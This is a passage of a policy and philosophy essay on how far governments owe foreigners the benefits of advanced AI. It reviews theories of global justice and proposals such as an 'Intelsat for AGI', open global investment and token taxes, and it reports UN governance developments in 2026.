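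He compares governments to lifeguards instead. Everyone on a beach has a duty to save a drowning swimmer, but if hundreds rushed in they would get in each other's way, so the beach appoints a lifeguard. Likewise, everyone has duties to everyone else, and people carry them out better by making each government responsible for particular people.

Goodin's defence of special duties to citizens justifies favouring them only if everyone has a competent protector. On his view, all governments are responsible for people without one, just as all the doctors in a hospital are responsible for a patient whom a clerical error has left off every doctor's list. He thinks the world has assigned protectors so badly that putting compatriots first is often, perhaps ordinarily, wrong. Foreign patients' own governments should act first, but a government that can't afford clinics can't protect its patients, so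 his defence requires rich governments to do a lot for foreigners.

David Miller gives citizens a stronger claim in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). He sees a nation as a community whose members share responsibility for what they decide together. Two countries might start out equally rich, but one conserves its resources while the other uses them up. If the thrifty country then had to restore equality, it would be paying for the other's choices, and neither would have much reason to be careful. Miller therefore rejects equality between countries. But he thinks everyone has a right to have their basic needs met, and that outsiders may have to help when a person's own state cannot.

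Children born after their country's resources are gone did not make the choices that left it poor, and neither did people living under a dictatorship, so national responsibility is a weak reason to let them stay poor. It is an even weaker reason to withhold the cure for a tropical disease, because no nation chooses to have such a disease.

Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, makes the sharpest distinction between citizens and foreigners. A state forces its laws on its citizens and claims to act in their name, so each citizen can demand to know why those laws leave her poorer than others. Foreigners can't make this demand, because the state neither governs them nor claims to act in their name. Nagel thinks trade agreements don't change this, because they are bargains between governments rather than laws imposed on individuals. But he still thinks we owe some minimal help to people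 who face starvation or an early death from an easily preventable disease, and the patients in the example clearly qualify.

### Singer's argument from rescue

The philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 paper *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, written while refugees from Bengal were starving, argued that distance makes no moral difference. Singer's principle is that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Under this principle, it doesn't matter whether the child is a neighbour or a foreigner, or how many other people could help.

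Singer also criticised governments. Britain had given almost £15 million to help the refugees, while its share of the cost of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, was expected to reach £440 million.

The usual objection is that the principle asks too much. After paying to deliver the cure, the government would have to fund the next cheapest way of saving lives, and the next, until its citizens were much poorer. Singer accepted this consequence, but he also offered a weaker version, which lets us stop when giving more would mean sacrificing anything morally significant.

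A government also differs from the person at the pond because it spends other people's money. Some philosophers think it would be good for taxpayers to help foreigners but wrong to force them. Anyone who holds this view but accepts taxes to help poor citizens has to explain, as Nagel tries to, why the state may enforce only duties between citizens.

### Five arguments for sharing advanced technology

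In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend the less demanding claim that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from technologies that could greatly improve human life, which may well include advanced AI. In their view, some people may deserve more than others, but nobody is entitled to keep all the benefits. The duties they describe fall on "technologists", by which they mean anyone with power over a technology, including policymakers. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer.

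In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births and kept them secret for more than three generations. After a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723, forceps became standard within a decade. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties, and the belt has saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

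The argument from *human rights* starts close to Nagel's minimum. If people have a right to health, and a technology is the only way or the best practical way to secure it, they have a claim to that technology. Critics can reply that this covers medicines but not AI in general. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that few rights depend on AI today, but they expect people to be entitled to better healthcare and education as technology makes these easier to provide. Critics can also say that the duty falls on each person's own state. The reply, which resembles Goodin's, is that when that state fails, the duty passes to whoever is most able to help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept a third objection, that the claim ends once everyone's basic needs are met.

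Their argument from *beneficence* has no such limit. Many people who find Singer too demanding would agree that we should do something extraordinarily good when it requires little sacrifice. One objection is that advanced AI takes enormous effort and money to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that a sacrifice can be large in itself and still small compared with what the whole world would gain. Some philosophers think the absolute size of the sacrifice always matters. This disagreement hardly matters for the cure, because the government has already built the AI and publishing a formula requires almost no further sacrifice.

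The third argument concerns luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country, and no child chooses where to be born. If this is unfair, fortunate people should help to correct it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend sharing technology instead of money by arguing that technology has an unusually large effect on people's opportunities, and that rich countries aren't sending enough money anyway. They have less to say to someone who agrees that the situation is unfair but denies that it creates a duty. They suggest that defenders of the argument can simply insist that fairness matters, and they rely on their other arguments to persuade anyone who still disagrees.

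The argument from *shared knowledge* is that AI developers owe a contribution in return for the knowledge they use. They draw on centuries of mathematics and science, and on text that people all over the world have written. In science, people who use shared knowledge are expected to add to it. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who passively benefit from a public good don't owe anything for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that training AI on this knowledge is an active, industrial use of it. Developers never agreed to join the scientific enterprise, but people who profit from a shared practice can owe it a fair contribution even if they never agreed to take part.

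Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that people still contribute today, for instance by mining minerals or teaching future engineers, and many may not get a fair return. This doesn't easily cover a young child or a farmer on a remote island. They suggest that nobody can sort out who contributed what, so the practical solution is to benefit everyone. That seems too quick, because even if we can't measure contributions exactly, someone who has written thousands of pages online has clearly contributed more to a language model than someone who has never used the internet. Taken alone, the argument from contribution would give some of the poorest people the smallest shares. It would help the patients much more if the AI had found the cure by studying their medical records.

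The last argument, about *global economic justice*, challenges Nagel directly. World trade is a system of cooperation whose rules carry penalties and whose effects people can't avoid. Some philosophers conclude that it must meet the same standards of justice as a state. Others, including Miller, propose weaker standards. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say the present system fails even those, because 650 million people are hungry and 150 million children are stunted. Their examples of unjust rules include trade agreements that protect industries in rich countries, and the practice of letting whoever rules a country sell its natural resources. On this argument, people who benefit from such a system, or have the power to correct its effects, should help correct them. Nagel could accept that particular rules are harmful and should change without accepting that everyone is owed a share of AI.

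Together these arguments make a strong case against a country keeping all the benefits of AI for itself, but they don't establish how large foreigners' share should be. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude only that everyone is owed "something significant" and leave open which institutions should provide it.

### Governments as trustees of humanity

Eyal Benvenisti, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, asks less of governments in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013). He writes that a state used to resemble a large estate surrounded by rivers or deserts, but now resembles a small apartment in a crowded high-rise with two hundred families, where what one family does affects the others and nobody can move out.

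Benvenisti (2013), in a summary of the article in *AJIL Symposium*, gives three reasons why a government should act as a trustee for humanity as well as for its own people. A nation can't really govern itself if decisions made elsewhere shape its citizens' lives. People have equal moral worth, so a government must be able to justify treating foreigners differently. And each state keeps for itself part of an Earth that belongs to everyone.

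Benvenisti still lets governments favour their citizens. In Benvenisti's view, their minimal duties are to consider foreigners' interests when making policy, to give affected foreigners a voice, and to accommodate them when the state loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe, a government may have to accept some losses. These duties don't depend on other countries doing the same, and they go beyond what governments have promised in treaties.

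*Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2026) argues that governments are trustees of humanity, and so must listen to foreigners when they make their own decisions. Empires also used to call themselves trustees for the people they ruled, but Benvenisti answers that his idea requires only that a government listen, and gives it no right to intervene abroad. The idea has some support in international law. Benvenisti notes that the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, though it was discussing fairness between generations.

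Under these duties, the officials who suspended Mythos 5 in June 2026 would have had to hear from foreign hospitals and consider what they would lose, but could still have suspended it. Officials could also satisfy a duty to consider foreigners with a paragraph that nobody reads, and an AI could write it for every decision. Benvenisti hopes that officials who have to listen and explain themselves will make better choices. They are more likely to do so if somebody can challenge their explanations.

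### Should affected foreigners have a vote?

The *all-affected principle* goes further, holding that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea back to Roman law. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle for deciding whom a democracy should include, but he also saw that it might give foreigners a vote. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to vote in American elections.

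Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle does lead to a worldwide electorate. Suppose a country wants to vote on whether to publish the cure and to include everyone the result will affect. Millions of foreigners would be affected if it published the cure but not if it kept the cure secret, so the country would need to know the result before it could decide who votes. It therefore has to include everyone whom any possible result could affect. And since voters might choose to decide almost any question, it has to include everyone whom any possible decision could affect, which for a powerful country is practically everyone on Earth.

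In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin proposes a new level of government that would decide only matters that cross borders. Everyone would have one vote for its representatives. He thinks it once made sense for only neighbours to vote together, because they affected each other most often and most deeply, but governments now affect many distant people just as much.

Even a worldwide vote might not help the patients much, because they number ten million among more than eight billion people and would have about one vote in 800. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses giving people more votes on decisions that affect them more. Goodin worries that people would exaggerate their stakes, and prefers equal votes in an assembly with so many responsibilities that everyone's stakes roughly balance out. Those stakes may never balance out for someone who is very poor and ill.

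Other critics reject the principle itself. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but argues that the principle then can't be used to decide where one electorate should end and another begin, which was its original purpose. Stilz, as Fung and Gray report, thinks that outsiders with different values could stop a community from governing itself, and that minorities could still lose every vote. Joseph Carens, writing about immigration, thinks that what a government decides matters more than who takes part in the decision. His point applies to the cure too, because if the patients have a right to it, they shouldn't have to win an election to get it.

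Fung and Gray also describe weaker versions, such as requiring decision-makers to review how their choices affect people. These are close to the duties Benvenisti describes and would be much easier to introduce than a world electorate.

### What each view requires for the cure

None of these writers discusses this case, so the table applies their arguments to it.

| View | The least the government must do |
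|---|---|
| Goodin on special duties | License the cure for free, and help pay for delivery where the patients' governments can't |
| Miller | Make the cure affordable, and help with delivery where the patients' governments can't |
| Nagel | Make the cure available to people who would otherwise die, with some help for the poorest |
| Singer | Fund delivery to everyone |
| Gabriel and Kasirzadeh | Make sure that patients actually get the cure, by whatever method works |
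| Benvenisti | Listen to the patients, license the cure if this costs nothing, and pay for delivery only in a catastrophe |
| All-affected principle | Give patients a say, after which any of the four choices could follow |

Every view rules out keeping quiet about the research, apart from the all-affected principle, which is about who decides. A government might have a good reason to hide the research if the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon, but it could still supply the drug.

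On all of these views, a government also must not harm foreigners to benefit its own citizens. It couldn't test an early version of the drug on patients abroad without telling them the risks. It also couldn't run an AI experiment that might damage hospitals in other countries just because its own citizens would gain from the results.

It is harder to say whether a free licence costs the government anything. It costs $96 million a year if the government would otherwise have sold the drug, but nothing if it would otherwise have kept the drug secret. A finance minister could cite this lost income to argue that Benvenisti's duty doesn't apply. But to sell the drug at $50, the government has to stop factories abroad from making it for $2, which goes beyond declining to help because it prevents others from helping. The best defence of the patent is that its income pays for research into the next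 cure.

The views differ most on whether a government should pay to deliver AI's benefits to foreigners, but a government wouldn't need to care much about foreigners to do so. As with PEPFAR, giving a foreigner's life 1/2,000 of the weight of a citizen's would be enough.

The disagreements would matter much more if the AI also earned the government $100 billion a year and everyone abroad already had enough food and basic healthcare. Nagel and Miller would let citizens keep the money. Under Singer's stronger principle, the government would have to give it away as long as foreigners gained more than citizens lost. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would give foreigners a share, though they don't say how much. Benvenisti would require the government to hear from foreigners before it decided.

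A government could avoid most of these duties by never asking its AI to study the disease. Singer's principle covers that choice, because looking for a cure is another way to prevent deaths. Benvenisti's duty to consider foreigners could also apply when ministers decide what the AI should work on. Nagel's minimum is less useful here, because nobody can call a disease easily preventable until someone finds out how to prevent it.

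## What arrangements would make governments give foreigners more weight?

Even a government that wants to share AI with foreigners can't oblige its successor to continue. This is a *commitment problem*: foreigners can't rely on a promise that costs nothing to break. In the earlier example, letting foreigners use spare AI capacity took 2 units of wellbeing from citizens and gave foreigners 60. A government with a *w* of 0.1 would share, but a successor with a *w* of zero would stop. The successor would carry on only if breaking the promise took more than 2 units from citizens, perhaps because other countries would close their markets to its companies. In general, a government keeps sharing if

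*w* × foreigners' gain + penalty for stopping > what sharing takes from citizens

An international agreement can raise the penalty for ending help to foreigners, or give other people a say in that decision, but it is unlikely to make a minister care more about strangers. So a useful test of any proposal is who could end it and how fast. A promise that depends on one government's yearly budget does badly on this test. The Trump administration, for example, cancelled most of USAID's programmes within seven weeks.

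### What rich countries could share

*Benefit sharing* means giving people outside the leading AI countries access to AI, its resources or its proceeds. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) compares the three. A country that gets chips or training can build AI for its own languages and farms, but chips are of little use without engineers. Access to finished models spares a country the expense of developing them, but only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Money is the most flexible option because people can spend it on AI or on something they need more.

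These options also differ in how easily someone can take them away.

| What foreigners get | Who could end it | How fast | What they would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model in an American data centre | The company or the US government | Hours | Work they have already done with it |
| Yearly aid paid from a tax on AI profits | The donor government | Weeks | Whatever the money has bought |
| Shares in an AI company | A government willing to freeze or confiscate them | Days, though owners could sue | Dividends they have already received |
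| Chips in their own country | The supplier, if it built in remote controls | Otherwise years, as the chips age | The chips |
| Published model weights | Nobody | Never | The model |

Companies have a commitment problem too. Under a *windfall clause*, an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold. It would promise this before earning such profits, when it has little to lose by doing so. OpenAI had a similar arrangement that capped investors' returns, with the excess going to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

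Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit sharing. Some people want to help poor countries grow. Others want those countries to be able to build and regulate AI themselves. Governments with frontier AI want allies, customers and cooperation on safety. The last motive is the most likely to survive a change of government, since even a government that gives foreigners no weight (a *w* of zero) wants allies. But it favours countries that have something to offer, and it has produced little funding so far. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank approved less than $8 million of financing to help other countries buy American AI.

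Sharing can leave a country worse off if the country comes to depend on promised access and the donor then withdraws it. Suppose a country's own AI programme is worth 60 units to it, and the United States offers access worth 100 if the country gives the programme up. If the access later stops, the country will be left with only 10 units, because its engineers will have moved away. It should accept only if it thinks the access has more than about a 56% chance of lasting. The United States could also threaten to withdraw the access to get something else, which is one of the dangers Dennis and colleagues describe.

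They also worry about misuse and about competition between countries, though the effect of sharing on competition is less clear. A country that expects a share of the winner's profits has less reason to race, but if it gets the winner's technology instead, it may be close enough to the leader to think racing is worthwhile. This is a reason to share money or finished products with rivals before sharing the means to train frontier models.

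### Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite communications network alone. It had the technology, and COMSAT, a company Congress had set up to build the network, raised $200 million from investors. But the government chose to share ownership with other countries. It wanted developing countries on its side against the Soviet Union, and it expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. It also needed foreign governments to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them.

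Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a satellite network. Members invested money and paid to use the satellites. In return, they got a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members would reduce that share, but never below 50.5%.

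The United States could therefore block any decision, but it needed another 12.5% of the votes to pass fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over matters such as budgets and launches, another 8.5% was enough, so the Europeans couldn't block those decisions forever. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

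Developing countries had no part in the first negotiations, because the United States wanted a quick agreement and expected to persuade them later. In exchange for speed and favourable terms, it promised its partners that it would renegotiate, and it kept that promise even though it expected to lose power. From 1973 it could hold no more than 40% of the votes, and COMSAT had to hand over management of the system by 1979.

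Intelsat reached every continent in 1969, five years after its founding, and had a rule against charging different prices in different places. When competitors forced it to lower its prices in rich countries, poor countries with no other supplier got the lower prices too, whether or not anyone in Washington was thinking about them.

The arrangement lasted 37 years. By 2001 rich countries had other satellites and fibre-optic cables, and the United States no longer had to compete with the Soviet Union for poor countries' loyalty. The members privatised Intelsat, leaving a small intergovernmental body to check that the new company kept serving countries that depended on it. Shared ownership delayed the end much longer than an aid budget would have, but the arrangement still ended not long after the American interest behind it did.

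### An Intelsat for AGI

In a January 2026 proposal for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill adapts this model to AGI. The founders of his "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban all other frontier training on their territory.

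| Owner | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, companies and other investors | 23% |

The founding countries have about 9% of the world's people but would own 67% of the project. MacAskill calls this unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries a real say.

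A country outside the project would be in good standing if it agreed not to train frontier models. It would then get the restricted access, trading rights and promises about its sovereignty described at the start, along with part of the 10%. Half of that 10% would be divided equally between countries and half by population. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year and 150 countries with six billion people qualified, Malawi would get about $500 million a year, or $23 per person. India would get less than $9 per person, and Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get more than $30,000 per person. Dividing it all by population would be fairer to people, but might give small countries less reason to sign.

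Countries that refused the terms would lose all AI-related trade, so a government that wanted its own frontier model to avoid depending on Washington would have to give up that plan or see its economy fall behind. The deal is much better for a country like Malawi than for one like India, because poor countries that were never going to train a frontier model would give up very little.

Under MacAskill's proposal, the United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, including which values to train into the AI and whether to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding countries. To keep the United States from taking over, MacAskill would put half the data centres abroad, give every founding country's leaders access to a kill switch, and give each founding country part of the encrypted weights.

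These safeguards protect the founders much better than anyone else. Malawi would have no kill switch, and its stake of about 0.05% would be far below the 1% investment that earns a seat on the board. If the founders all agreed to stop paying outsiders, outsiders could only start training models again, and by then they would be far behind. The treaty would also have to be replaced within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then the United States might need its partners far less, so renegotiation might increase American power, whereas Intelsat's renegotiation reduced it.

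Washington would have reason to agree to this because it would share the expense and secure its supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold the machines that make chips. MacAskill admits that such threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they think AGI is close. That seems right, though governments that think AGI is close may also be more tempted to seize it.

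### Letting foreigners own the company

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes relying on ordinary share ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares. A single country might own up to 20%. Bostrom, a philosopher who studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks existing property law may be more reliable than an institution that governments invent in a hurry.

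He proposes to address the commitment problem by making confiscation difficult. Governments would promise in laws and treaties not to nationalize the company or impose punitive taxes on it. The company would put some of its data centres abroad, where another government could seize them if the United States broke its promise. And many rich and powerful people, including Americans, would own shares and fight to keep them.

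Bostrom argues that letting people worldwide buy shares in AI companies would be fairer to the world than a nationalized American project. He compares the two arrangements' Gini coefficients, which are higher when ownership is more unequal. If Americans share a national project equally and foreigners get nothing, 4.2% of the world's people own it all, and the coefficient is about 0.96. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. Taxes on dividends and profits would spread the gains further.

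Most of the difference comes from including well-off foreigners. A pensioner in Norway would gain, while a farmer in Malawi who owns no shares would be no better off under either model. A poor American would probably do worse than under nationalization. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them. If a government did this in one go, a later government would have to confiscate the shares to undo it, which is harder than not sending next year's aid. But Western governments have shown that they are willing to freeze foreign assets, as they did with Russia's reserves.

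Critics doubt that even the United States could credibly promise not to take the company over. Bostrom replies that this makes his model less likely but no less desirable, and that investors still trust the United States enough to buy its bonds. But a government that defaults on its bonds soon has trouble borrowing. If it seized a company that had just built AGI, it might never need to borrow again, so the risk of losing access to credit might not deter it.

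Another complaint is that the model rewards the founders and early investors of AI companies for taking risks with everyone's lives. Bostrom thinks moral criticism and somewhat higher taxes are better responses than confiscating their gains after the fact. Foreigners without shares would still bear the risk and have no claim on the profits.

Owning shares also doesn't guarantee access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners without changing anyone's shareholding. The host government would keep that power under Bostrom's model, so a foreign hospital might own shares in a company and still be unable to use its best product.

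### Taxing AI where people use it

A poor country could also raise money from AI without relying on anyone's generosity. Irwin and colleagues propose a *token tax*, which a government would charge on the text that models process for users in its country. With a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer in Kenya $20 would owe the Kenyan government $2, even if the model ran in Virginia.

Companies could cheat by misreporting how many tokens they sold. Irwin and colleagues therefore want the cloud provider that runs the model to check the count from outside. If that failed, the provider would charge a standard rate based on average use and, as a last resort, inspect the system itself. These measures work less well when the only data centre is in a country that doesn't want to help. They also miss people who run an open-weight model on their own machines, because nobody sells them tokens.

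The revenue would be small at first. If one in ten people in a country of 20 million spent $5 a month on AI, a 10% tax would raise $12 million a year, or 60 cents a person. The tax covers only final consumers, so businesses would pay nothing on AI they used to make other products. This makes it closely resemble the value-added tax that many countries already charge on foreign digital services.

The country's own people would also pay part of the tax, to the extent that the company passed it on in higher prices. If the company raised its price by the full $2, Kenyan users would pay the whole tax and nothing would come from California.

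Still, a token tax does better on the commitment test than most aid, because the country that benefits decides whether to keep it. The American government could not repeal the tax, but it could retaliate. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies the day before the first payments were due, after Trump had broken off trade talks over it. Kenya would find such pressure harder to resist than Canada did. A group of countries that adopted the same tax together could resist better.

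### Companies, governments, coalitions and treaty bodies

How foreigners fare depends partly on whether they can pay.

| Who controls the leading AI | Foreigners who can pay | Foreigners who can't pay | Who could end this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | Much the same service as citizens | Free versions and some charity | A company, or its government by order |
| One government | Access when it suits the government | Aid, if voters and officials allow it | The next government |
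| A coalition like MacAskill's | Restricted access, if their country accepts the terms | A small share of the profits | The main members |
| A treaty body open to all countries | Access on common terms | Possibly the most, since their governments would have votes | Any major power that refused to join or pay |

A company wants a paying customer in Lagos as much as one in Ohio, but it has little reason to serve someone with no money. At the start of 2025, ChatGPT's standard subscription was $20 a month everywhere. Dennis and colleagues calculate that this was at least a fifth of an average person's income in a low-income country. Competition and the wish for new users can bring prices down. Later that year, OpenAI introduced a plan in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5. Many Indians can afford that, but it is still too much for people living on a dollar or two a day.

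A government can tax the company and give the AI away on a scale no company could afford. But its voters would expect it to put them first, and foreigners would lose the company as an ally. If the government cared only about citizens, nationalization would probably be worse than private ownership for nearly all foreigners.

Fewer people would be foreigners if a coalition controlled AI instead of a single country. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal have more than twice as many citizens as the United States alone, and they would watch each other. But his project is meant to be a monopoly, at least for a while, so that its members can slow down when AI becomes dangerous. Foreigners would benefit from that caution, although they could no longer turn to a Chinese or French supplier if the coalition cut them off. Having that option may currently protect them more than any government's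 promise.

A body open to every country would have the best claim to act for everyone. Forethought considers a UN-led project more legitimate than a coalition but less feasible, and more vulnerable to a stalemate in the Security Council. A treaty wouldn't fully solve the commitment problem either, because a country can withdraw. On his first day back in office, Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, and it left a year later. But a year is far longer than seven weeks, and would give a hospital time to find another model.

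In the near future, foreigners would probably do best with several competing companies in more than one country, combined with taxes that poor countries collect themselves and shares that someone buys for them. None of these depends on a generous government staying in power. They would do much less for people without electricity or internet, who would still depend on aid.

### What existed by late 2026

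The main obstacle to a treaty body is opposition from the United States. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the same meeting French President Emmanuel Macron said that every region should develop its own models and computing power.

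The UN has so far created forums for discussion. Its scientific panel of 40 experts began work in February. In July the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's abilities, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported from the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later noted that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. The Dialogue gives foreigners some of the voice that Benvenisti thinks governments owe them, though the leading AI countries don't have to act on what they hear.

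On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit in Bridgetown, where Guterres called for talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted small countries to have their own kill switch to cut off a foreign model in an emergency. She also thought a developer should pay if its AI hacked a Barbadian bank. Barbados could write both conditions into its contracts, but a developer might prefer to lose such a small market. Macron suggested that companies should have to accept agreed safety principles before selling in a market. This would work much better if the European Union joined in.

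The UN has been slower to arrange funding than meetings. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists, among the UN's steps so far, a report from the secretary-general to the General Assembly on voluntary ways to pay for AI skills and infrastructure in poorer countries. In July 2026 Secretary-General Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had offered centres for a training network. The fund was still a proposal in November.

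*AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting a joint initiative in five countries. Their target of mobilising at least $1 billion is not a commitment. China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization in July with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, written for COP31, this year's UN climate conference, recognises that developing countries need finance and computing power to use AI, but its signatories take on "no new obligations".

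Donors' earlier pledges were small. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million (about $100 million at the time) to AI for development in Africa, or about 7 cents per African. In 2024 an American-led partnership pledged another $100 million for developing countries. Together, the two pledges equal about a thousandth of the aid donors gave in 2025. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for the fund.
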